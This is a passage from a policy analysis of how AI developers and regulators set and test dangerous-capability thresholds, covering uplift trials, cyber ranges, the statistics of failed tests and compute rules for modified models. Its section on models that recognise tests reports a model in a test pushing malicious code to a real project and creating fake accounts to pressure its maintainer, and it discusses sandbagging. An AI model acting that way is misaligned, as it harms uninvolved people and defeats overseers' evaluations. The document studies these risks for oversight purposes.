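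Smaller revisions also made the policy harder for outsiders to check. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped tests fixed in advance, a rule that 1% of compute should go to elicitation, and a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. It said that good tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that research had not advanced enough to justify a precise buffer. The same revision downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a checkpoint, because the company no longer thought that ability required ASL-3 safeguards.

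Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of the four current thresholds in the half-year since the previous report. The company revised the test for automated research on July 8, a week before the cut-off date for the models in the report. Under the revised test, AI must double the pace of progress compared with what would have happened without it, and progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI keeps it at the old speed, only the first condition is met. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress isn't evidence of that. The reason makes sense, but the timing shows how a company can change a threshold while its models are close to it.

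#### OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The 2023 version had a Critical level for models persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it could handle them through limits on political campaigning, rules for the model's behaviour and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing and argues that OpenAI should track the danger even if society also needs to respond to it. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

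The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for committing the company to little, because it does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. It also says that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Events in August 2026 largely confirmed this second criticism. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI had to pause some internal work until it met the new controls, and within two weeks it was rewriting the framework.

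### Would one model get the same rating everywhere?

The companies would probably agree most often about help with known biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the novice in almost the same way, and their 2025 decisions were consistent. Google's wording is similar, but its threshold depends on an estimate of added harm, so two teams with identical test results could disagree about how many attackers exist and how often they would succeed. The labels can also be misleading, because Google's "Critical" level for biology is closer to OpenAI's "High" level than to OpenAI's "Critical" level.

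OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratings would differ sharply for cyberattack. OpenAI rates Astra Critical, but the model would cross no cyber threshold at Anthropic, because Anthropic has none. OpenAI would almost certainly have rated Mythos Preview at least High, since that model automated the discovery and exploitation of valuable flaws. The two companies might still have restricted both models in similar ways, as Anthropic's treatment of Mythos suggests, but a regulator that relied on each developer's own ratings would designate only Astra.

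Developers' thresholds for automated AI research differ in how much acceleration they require. If AI doubled a company's pace of progress for several months, Anthropic's threshold would be met once the company judged that the trend would lead to further acceleration. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, or a superhuman AI scientist, so a doubling could fall far short. Google's threshold uses the word "substantially", which might include a doubling. These differences already matter. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

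### Private thresholds in public law

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

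The law therefore makes a published threshold enforceable, but the company chooses where to set it. Officials can penalise a developer for ignoring its threshold but not for setting it too high. They also have no power to declare that a model has crossed it. The EU's code of practice similarly lets companies define their own tiers of risk, although the European Commission can test models and order changes under the AI Act.

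Companies have also separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian law and the European code. According to that document, the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's definitions in separate documents. The legal and voluntary documents overlap, but the designations of Astra and of Anthropic's automated research came from the voluntary policies. A company may be able to weaken those policies without changing the document the law requires it to follow.

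Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would include outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

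## Testing whether a model has a dangerous capability

When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, it had concluded only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Whether a test can rule out a danger depends on its design, how often testers repeat it, and how hard they try to make the model succeed. Testers mostly use question sets, trials with human volunteers, and simulated targets.

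### Question sets

Question sets are the cheapest of these tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing office, which the government had recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem has 600 realistic questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. The answers could serve good or bad ends, but the questions are not openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally got about half the questions right. The best got about 67%.

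Models usually answered questions even after flagging them as potentially dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This finding concerns safeguards, so the accuracy figures matter more for a rule that designates models by capability.

DualChem has 600 questions, so a score of 67% has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. It can therefore rank models fairly reliably, but it can't show at what score a model becomes dangerous. Nobody knows whether a chemical attack becomes more likely when a model improves from 50% to 67%, or by how much.

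A high score on a biology benchmark can be misleading. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). A rule based on that benchmark alone might have designated o3 as dangerous in the hands of beginners. But answering an expert's question is different from helping a beginner who doesn't know what to ask and must then carry out the answer by hand.

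Published questions also become less useful as tests as models learn them, so Scale keeps DualChem's questions private. Human volunteers can find published questions too. In a 2026 study, a few participants came across questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online.

### Trials with human novices

In an uplift trial, the organisers randomly divide volunteers into groups, give one group the model, and compare what the groups achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks the volunteers worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried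 to make a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

All the volunteers could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught the volunteers the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each one came from.

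Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the organisers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

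These results are weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that rise would need more than 300 people in each group.

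The models' mistakes also account for some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the volunteers' notebooks and chat records for a task that required joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right pieces, of whom only 12 succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41% instead of 21%. (The 29 may also have been more able than the others, which would make 41% too high for a typical novice.)

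Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial's results therefore apply to models from mid-2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, when newer models were already on sale. A regulator who waited for such a trial before designating a model would nearly always be judging an old one.

#### Trials on a computer

Uplift is much larger when the whole task takes place on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the true figure is probably between 2.6 and 6.9. Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. Nearly 90% of participants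 reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

Those comparisons slightly overstate the novices' performance relative to the experts', since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort. Even so, the gap between the digital and physical results is too large to dismiss. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Because an attacker has to do both, the physical trial is closer to the harm that legislators worry about, although the digital trial gives a clearer result.

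#### Small trials and the comparison group

Most trials are far smaller than these. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies published from 2023 onwards, including earlier laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. It also includes the trial behind Anthropic's biological designation of Claude Opus 4, in which participants planned how to acquire a weapon. Opus 4 raised their scores 2.53-fold, and Sonnet 4, a weaker model, raised them 1.70-fold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards only to Opus 4. The study reported these ratios without a test of statistical significance, and no outside standard determines what ratio should trigger the stronger safeguards.

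In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer Reflection reported a trial of its model Beam. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and the testers checked each plan for 14 necessary elements. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, so the difference between the groups depended on three people. Reflection acknowledges that it is not statistically significant. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could show only whether Beam was more dangerous than a model people already had. That comparison is suitable for a company deciding whether to release a model, but not for applying a rule that sets a fixed level of danger.

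Trials of novices also leave out people with training. A biologist stuck on one difficult step may gain more from a model than a beginner stuck on all of them, and would be more dangerous afterwards. Trials with experts are rare. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with 30 experts and found no significant uplift, but it tested Claude 3, an older model.

Estimates of how much the uplift found in a trial would increase real-world harm rest on opinion alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expected other obstacles, such as a lack of motive or materials, to offset much of the uplift.

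### Simulated networks

For cyberattacks, testers can do without human volunteers and let the model attack a purpose-built network, called a cyber range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on December 1, 2026. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weakness planted for the model to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

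Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details of the runs.

| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

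Several testing conditions made the task easier. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is correct for a test of capability but means the results don't show what a member of the public could do with either model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team is a more serious limitation than the disabled safeguards, because a real team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical attack.

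Another outside test suggests that this could matter a good deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, scored both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on short, separate tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. GPT-6 Astra's advantage on Zero Energy therefore came from skills other than evasion, the skill it would most need against an alert defender.

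Irregular's results also show why short tasks are a poor basis for a threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, but on Zero Energy one always succeeded and the other always failed. Small differences in reliability add up over the many steps of a long attack.

Hardened targets are systems whose owners have carefully closed off the usual weaknesses. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but the same model took over AISI's hardened network. Both findings can be true because "hardened" has no standard meaning. OpenAI's Critical threshold nevertheless depends on the word. A model meets the threshold if it can either develop zero-day exploits for many hardened real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general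 goal. AISI considers its results to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results are more direct evidence of the second ability, because the models took over a hardened network on their own. They are weaker evidence of the first, because AISI tested one simulated network.

The Zero Energy range can no longer distinguish between the best models. The two Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

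### What a failed test rules out

A single success proves that a model can do something, at least under the conditions of the test. Failures are harder to interpret. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

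p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails 20 times in a row, the upper bound on its success rate is about 14%, because a model that succeeds about one time in seven would still have a 5% chance of failing all 20 attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the bound, which is 15% for 20 attempts and 6% for 50.

These bounds are less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 99.4% chance of at least one success. The table shows the same calculation for different numbers of failed tests.

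| Attempts in the test, all failed | Upper bound on success per attempt | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | More than 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | More than 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, testers would need 5,841 attempts without a success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, these would cost about $980,000. But costs vary enormously between models. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. At DeepSeek's price, testers could make the 5,841 attempts for about $7,000, and an attacker could make 100 for $119.

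If the attempts are not independent, an attacker may gain little from repeating them. A model that lacks one essential piece of knowledge will fail on the hundredth attempt for the same reason as on the first. But a better tool or a hint from an accomplice might turn every failure into a success, and testers would not discover this by repeating the same attempt.

Small numbers of attempts also make comparisons unreliable. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an older, easier range in six of ten attempts, while the earlier version did so in three. If two models both succeed 45% of the time and each makes ten attempts, their results will differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The later version also solved, in three of ten attempts, an industrial control system range that no model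 had solved before, which is better evidence of improvement.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. This uncertainty hardly matters for designation, because an attacker with a 78% chance of success is dangerous enough. It would matter more to a company that wanted to rely on the same model to test its own defences, since the model could fail as often as 22% of the time.

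### Elicitation

The bounds above apply only to the model as the testers set it up. The same model might pass a test it had failed if it were given better tools, more computing time or further training. A model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested, but it can pass without that ability only through lucky guesses, faulty marking or memorised answers. A score is therefore best read as a lower bound on capability.

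Access to tools can greatly raise a model's score on a capability test. In Project Naptime, an experiment described in 2024, Google security researchers Glazunov and Brand gave language models a debugger, a code browser and a way to run programs, and let them try several times. On one set of tests about memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to the maximum of 1.00. A regulator relying on the original score would have concluded that the model could hardly do the task.

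Test results also depend on how much text and computing power a model is allowed to use. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1 ran out of its text allowance. According to the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of talks by researchers, testers often run evaluations with only a fraction of the computing power that models have in real use. AISI has also acknowledged that its tests of open-weight models may slightly understate their best performance because nobody tuned the models for the tests.

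Human volunteers often fail to elicit a model's full capability. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone frequently did better than novices using the same models, so the novices were lowering the score. In the Massachusetts laboratory, 40% of the volunteers given models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. Heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models coped much worse with badly written prompts than newer ones, so the same volunteers, with no more skill, might get more from newer models.

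#### Testing a harmful modification

The revoked American definition of dual-use foundation models covered models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks. Testing only the original model can't settle whether it meets that description. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested this more directly by training the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, as Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, OpenAI gave the model access to a web browser and rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating threats. For cyberattack, OpenAI trained the model on hacking exercises in which it could write and run code.

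The modified gpt-oss models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. They were at most slightly better in biology than other open-weight models and did not substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

This experiment is better evidence than an ordinary test, because OpenAI had more computing power and expertise than most of the people who might misuse the model. If its staff could not make the model dangerous, a lone criminal was unlikely to manage it that year. But the experiment gives only a lower bound on how dangerous the model could become, because the team tried particular methods for a limited time, and anyone with a copy of the weights can try better methods later. The comparison with o3 also shows only that the model was less capable than one OpenAI had rated acceptable,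 so the conclusion depends on that rating being right.

A regulator could define "easily" as a set amount of effort, such as a week of work by a small team with a stated amount of computing power, and require the developer to test the model after that much harmful training. Testing only the original model provides no evidence of what it could do after such training.

### Models that recognise tests

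Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. An incident in 2026 shows why this is difficult to deal with. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

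Newer Claude models behaved better in similar tests, but they also noted more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training improved the models or they behaved well because they recognised the test. In the second case, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

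That dispute is about propensity. In a test of capability, the concern is that a model might recognise the test and do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. The statistics of failed attempts assume that the model is trying, so if it isn't, even 5,841 failures prove very little. A success shows that the model has the capability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. The Zero Energy results for the two Astra models are therefore much more secure than a record with no successes would have been.

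A model may recognise a test or deliberately underperform, and testers have several ways to check for this. They read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. They also make a scenario more or less realistic and see whether the results change. For example, after the Mythos 5 incident, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks. To detect deliberate underperformance, testers can train the model briefly on the task itself. A weak model should improve gradually, while one that was holding back may improve suddenly. Testers can also compare a score with the model's results on related tasks and with its work for real users.

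None of these checks is conclusive. Some models can solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and a model may recognize a test that the testers thought was realistic. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. But the report also lists as limitations that hidden capabilities might be stronger, and that models might recognize tests more often, than the company believed.

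#### METR's review of the August Risk Report

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models acting on goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and only to a lesser extent because of safeguards or training in good behaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

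The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version, and these led them to think less of its monitoring than outsiders would.

If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, that assurance gets weaker as models improve, because the next model may be more capable without being any better behaved. The case for safety also depends on capability tests, which depend on the model performing as well as it can. Someone who trusted Anthropic's safeguards could accept a more capable model without much worry, but on METR's reasoning every significant gain in capability requires a new assessment.

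### Where the tests can support a yes-or-no line

A yes-or-no line is most practical for cyberattack. Testers can see whether an exploit works or whether the model has taken over a network, without needing a human volunteer or having to judge the quality of a plan. A workable rule would have to specify the target network, the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and whether defenders are present. With those details fixed, GPT-6.2 Astra clearly belongs above a line drawn at Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol below it. A failed test is weaker evidence than a pass, because a model that fails might succeed with better tools. A test range may also need replacing soon after it is built.

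In biology and chemistry, tests can show whether a model has crossed a threshold for knowledge, but not whether it gives significant help in making a weapon. Question sets and computer-based trials can establish that a model answers better than experts or makes novices several times as accurate. Making a weapon also takes physical work, and the best evidence on whether models help with that is a single trial, which had too few successes to be conclusive and tested models that developers have since replaced. In this field it is reasonable to designate a model when nobody can rule out the danger, as long as officials present the designation as a precaution and don't claim that tests have shown the model to be dangerous.

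The ability to automate AI research is even harder to test for. METR found that much of Anthropic's confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. If people with that much access cannot tell whether a company has crossed the threshold, a regulator relying on published figures is unlikely to be able to.

There is no accepted test for escape from human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on companies' benchmarks may only mean that the models learned in training to do well on them. Testers can measure some of the skills a model would need to escape, including hacking, and a rule could set thresholds for those skills. Such a rule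 would designate models that could resist control if they tried, regardless of whether they would try.

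## How modification, copying and progress shift the boundary

A test result applies to one version of a model at one time. Developers keep training a model after release, other people modify or compress it, and competitors reach the same ability more cheaply. Meanwhile, software maintainers fix the vulnerabilities that made the ability dangerous. A designation rule therefore needs a way to determine which later models it covers and for how long.

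### What a designation covers

If a regulator designated a single set of weights, a developer could take the model out of the category in an afternoon, because one more step of training changes the file. Nobody could dispute which file was in the category, though, since software can check whether two files are identical.

A designation could instead cover a family, meaning the original weights and every version descended from them. This requires a rule for when a descendant has changed enough to count as a new model. A third possibility is to designate a model together with its tools, since an attack uses both. But users change their tools constantly, and the company that adds the tools often did not develop the model. The most workable choice is probably to designate the family and test it with the best tools available.

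The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all versions that a provider itself develops from one large pre-training run as the same model.

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the main run. Z.ai advertised "emergent cyber capabilities" among those gains. Under the Commission's definition, GLM-5.3 is still the same model as GLM-5.2. A designation of GLM-5.2 would therefore have carried over automatically, but an earlier finding that the model was harmless might have carried over too. To guard against this, the Commission requires a provider to notify it again if the facts behind an exemption change substantially.

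### The one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on the safety duties.

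Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would cross the line at about a third of that, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the EU's threshold for training a whole model with systemic risk. Fine-tuning that used 1% of the original compute, a typical share in 2024, would take 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the amount needed to cross the line. For DeepSeek-V3, the line is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

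Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A modifier who did not know Llama's total compute would therefore have a threshold almost four times lower than one who did.

The Commission chose a relative figure because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It also reasons that the original provider cannot foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is a lot to expect when anyone can retrain an open-weight model for any purpose.

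The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold of a third of the original compute, and its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit because most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. The law firm DLA Piper reports seeing fine-tuning that quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities with far less compute than that. And if three companies modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, they would add 90% in total without any of them reaching the threshold.

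The guidelines are not binding and the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a modification below that figure as significant, but it would first have to find out about it.

### Distilled and compressed copies

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with less numerical precision, so it can run on cheaper hardware. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that go into a model. A compressed copy of Llama 3.1 405B should therefore still count as above 10^25 FLOP, even though compressing it takes very little computing. The person who compresses it does not become a provider.

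Distillation is treated more leniently. The developer does not have to count the compute used to train the model its own model learns from, but it does have to count the compute used to generate private training text, including text it discards. If it generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate publicly available text does not count.

In the earlier invented example, a 10-billion-parameter model learns from two trillion tokens written by a much larger model. Its official total is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP if the text is private, but 1.2 × 10^23 if the text is public. Publishing the text would therefore cut the total by more than 90% without changing the model. Either way, the Commission would have to designate a dangerous distilled model individually.

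The guidelines don't make clear whether a small model that a company distils from its own large one counts as part of the same family. It might, because the guidelines list distillation among the techniques a provider may use while developing a model, even though an identical small model from a competitor would not count.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

An alternative is to test what a modification did. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose measuring the original and altered models' capability levels in four broad cognitive domains and adding up the differences:

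d = Σ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

Here Cₒ,ᵢ and Cₐ,ᵢ are the original and altered models' levels in domain i. If d exceeds a set threshold, the altered model counts as new. The study describes the threshold as a policy choice and does not propose one.

Successive changes in the same direction add up in a sum, so a regulator who compared the latest version with the original would notice a long series of small modifications. But a sum can hide where the change occurred. A version that improves by half a level in all four domains and one that improves by two levels in a single domain both have d = 2, although the larger jump may be more worrying. A version that lost two levels would also have d = 2.

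Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In this formula, c_obs is how often the models agree, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. If both models get 80% of four-option questions right, chance agreement is about 65%. If they agree on 90% of the questions, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement.

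Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad profiles because general-purpose models are supposed to handle many tasks. They accept that a profile would miss improvements in only a few tasks. This is a serious drawback for designation, because a model retrained solely to help with pathogens might look almost unchanged. Regulators would do better to repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities and use the general comparison as a supplement.

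Testing every modified model would be expensive, so the study suggests experiments to find out whether simple measures, such as compute or the amount of new data, predict changes in behaviour. Researchers could, for example, compress several models to different degrees and test each version. A single figure such as one third is unlikely to suit every kind of modification, because the results would probably differ by method and removing an ability is much easier than adding one.

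### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Even if nobody modifies a designated model, other developers will eventually match it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips let a developer buy more computing operations per dollar, and better training methods produce better performance from the same number of operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

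As AI development becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the "performance effect"). New dangers will therefore usually appear first in a few companies' models and spread later.

Chips for AI have roughly doubled in performance per dollar every two years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If both trends continue, a rough calculation for the slow end of that range is that a capability that costs $70 million to train today would cost about $16 million after one year, $4 million after two and $900,000 after three. At the fast end, it would cost about $800,000 after one year.

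The performance effect weakens when performance on a task has a ceiling. Once a model recognises handwritten digits almost perfectly, for example, spending more improves it very little, and smaller developers catch up. Where leading developers stay ahead, Pilz and colleagues suggest using their models to build defences before weaker models with the same dangerous ability spread.

The calculation covers only developers who train their own models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the top open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive.

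### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short cyber tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used few networks.

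CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI found a shorter average lag for capability in general. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates public from private ones.

| Measure | Lag behind the best closed models |
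|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

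Open models look much closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones, perhaps because their developers train with the published tests in mind. A regulator should probably trust the private results more. But even a ten-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to write a regulation.

### The Mythos Preview case

If officials had set a fixed threshold at the cyber ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April 2026, another model would have reached it within a few weeks.

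OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level to Anthropic's Mythos Preview the same month. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The next best models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, scored 52.4% and 48.6%. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview therefore did not keep the ability within one company, although they may have given the selected defenders an early start.

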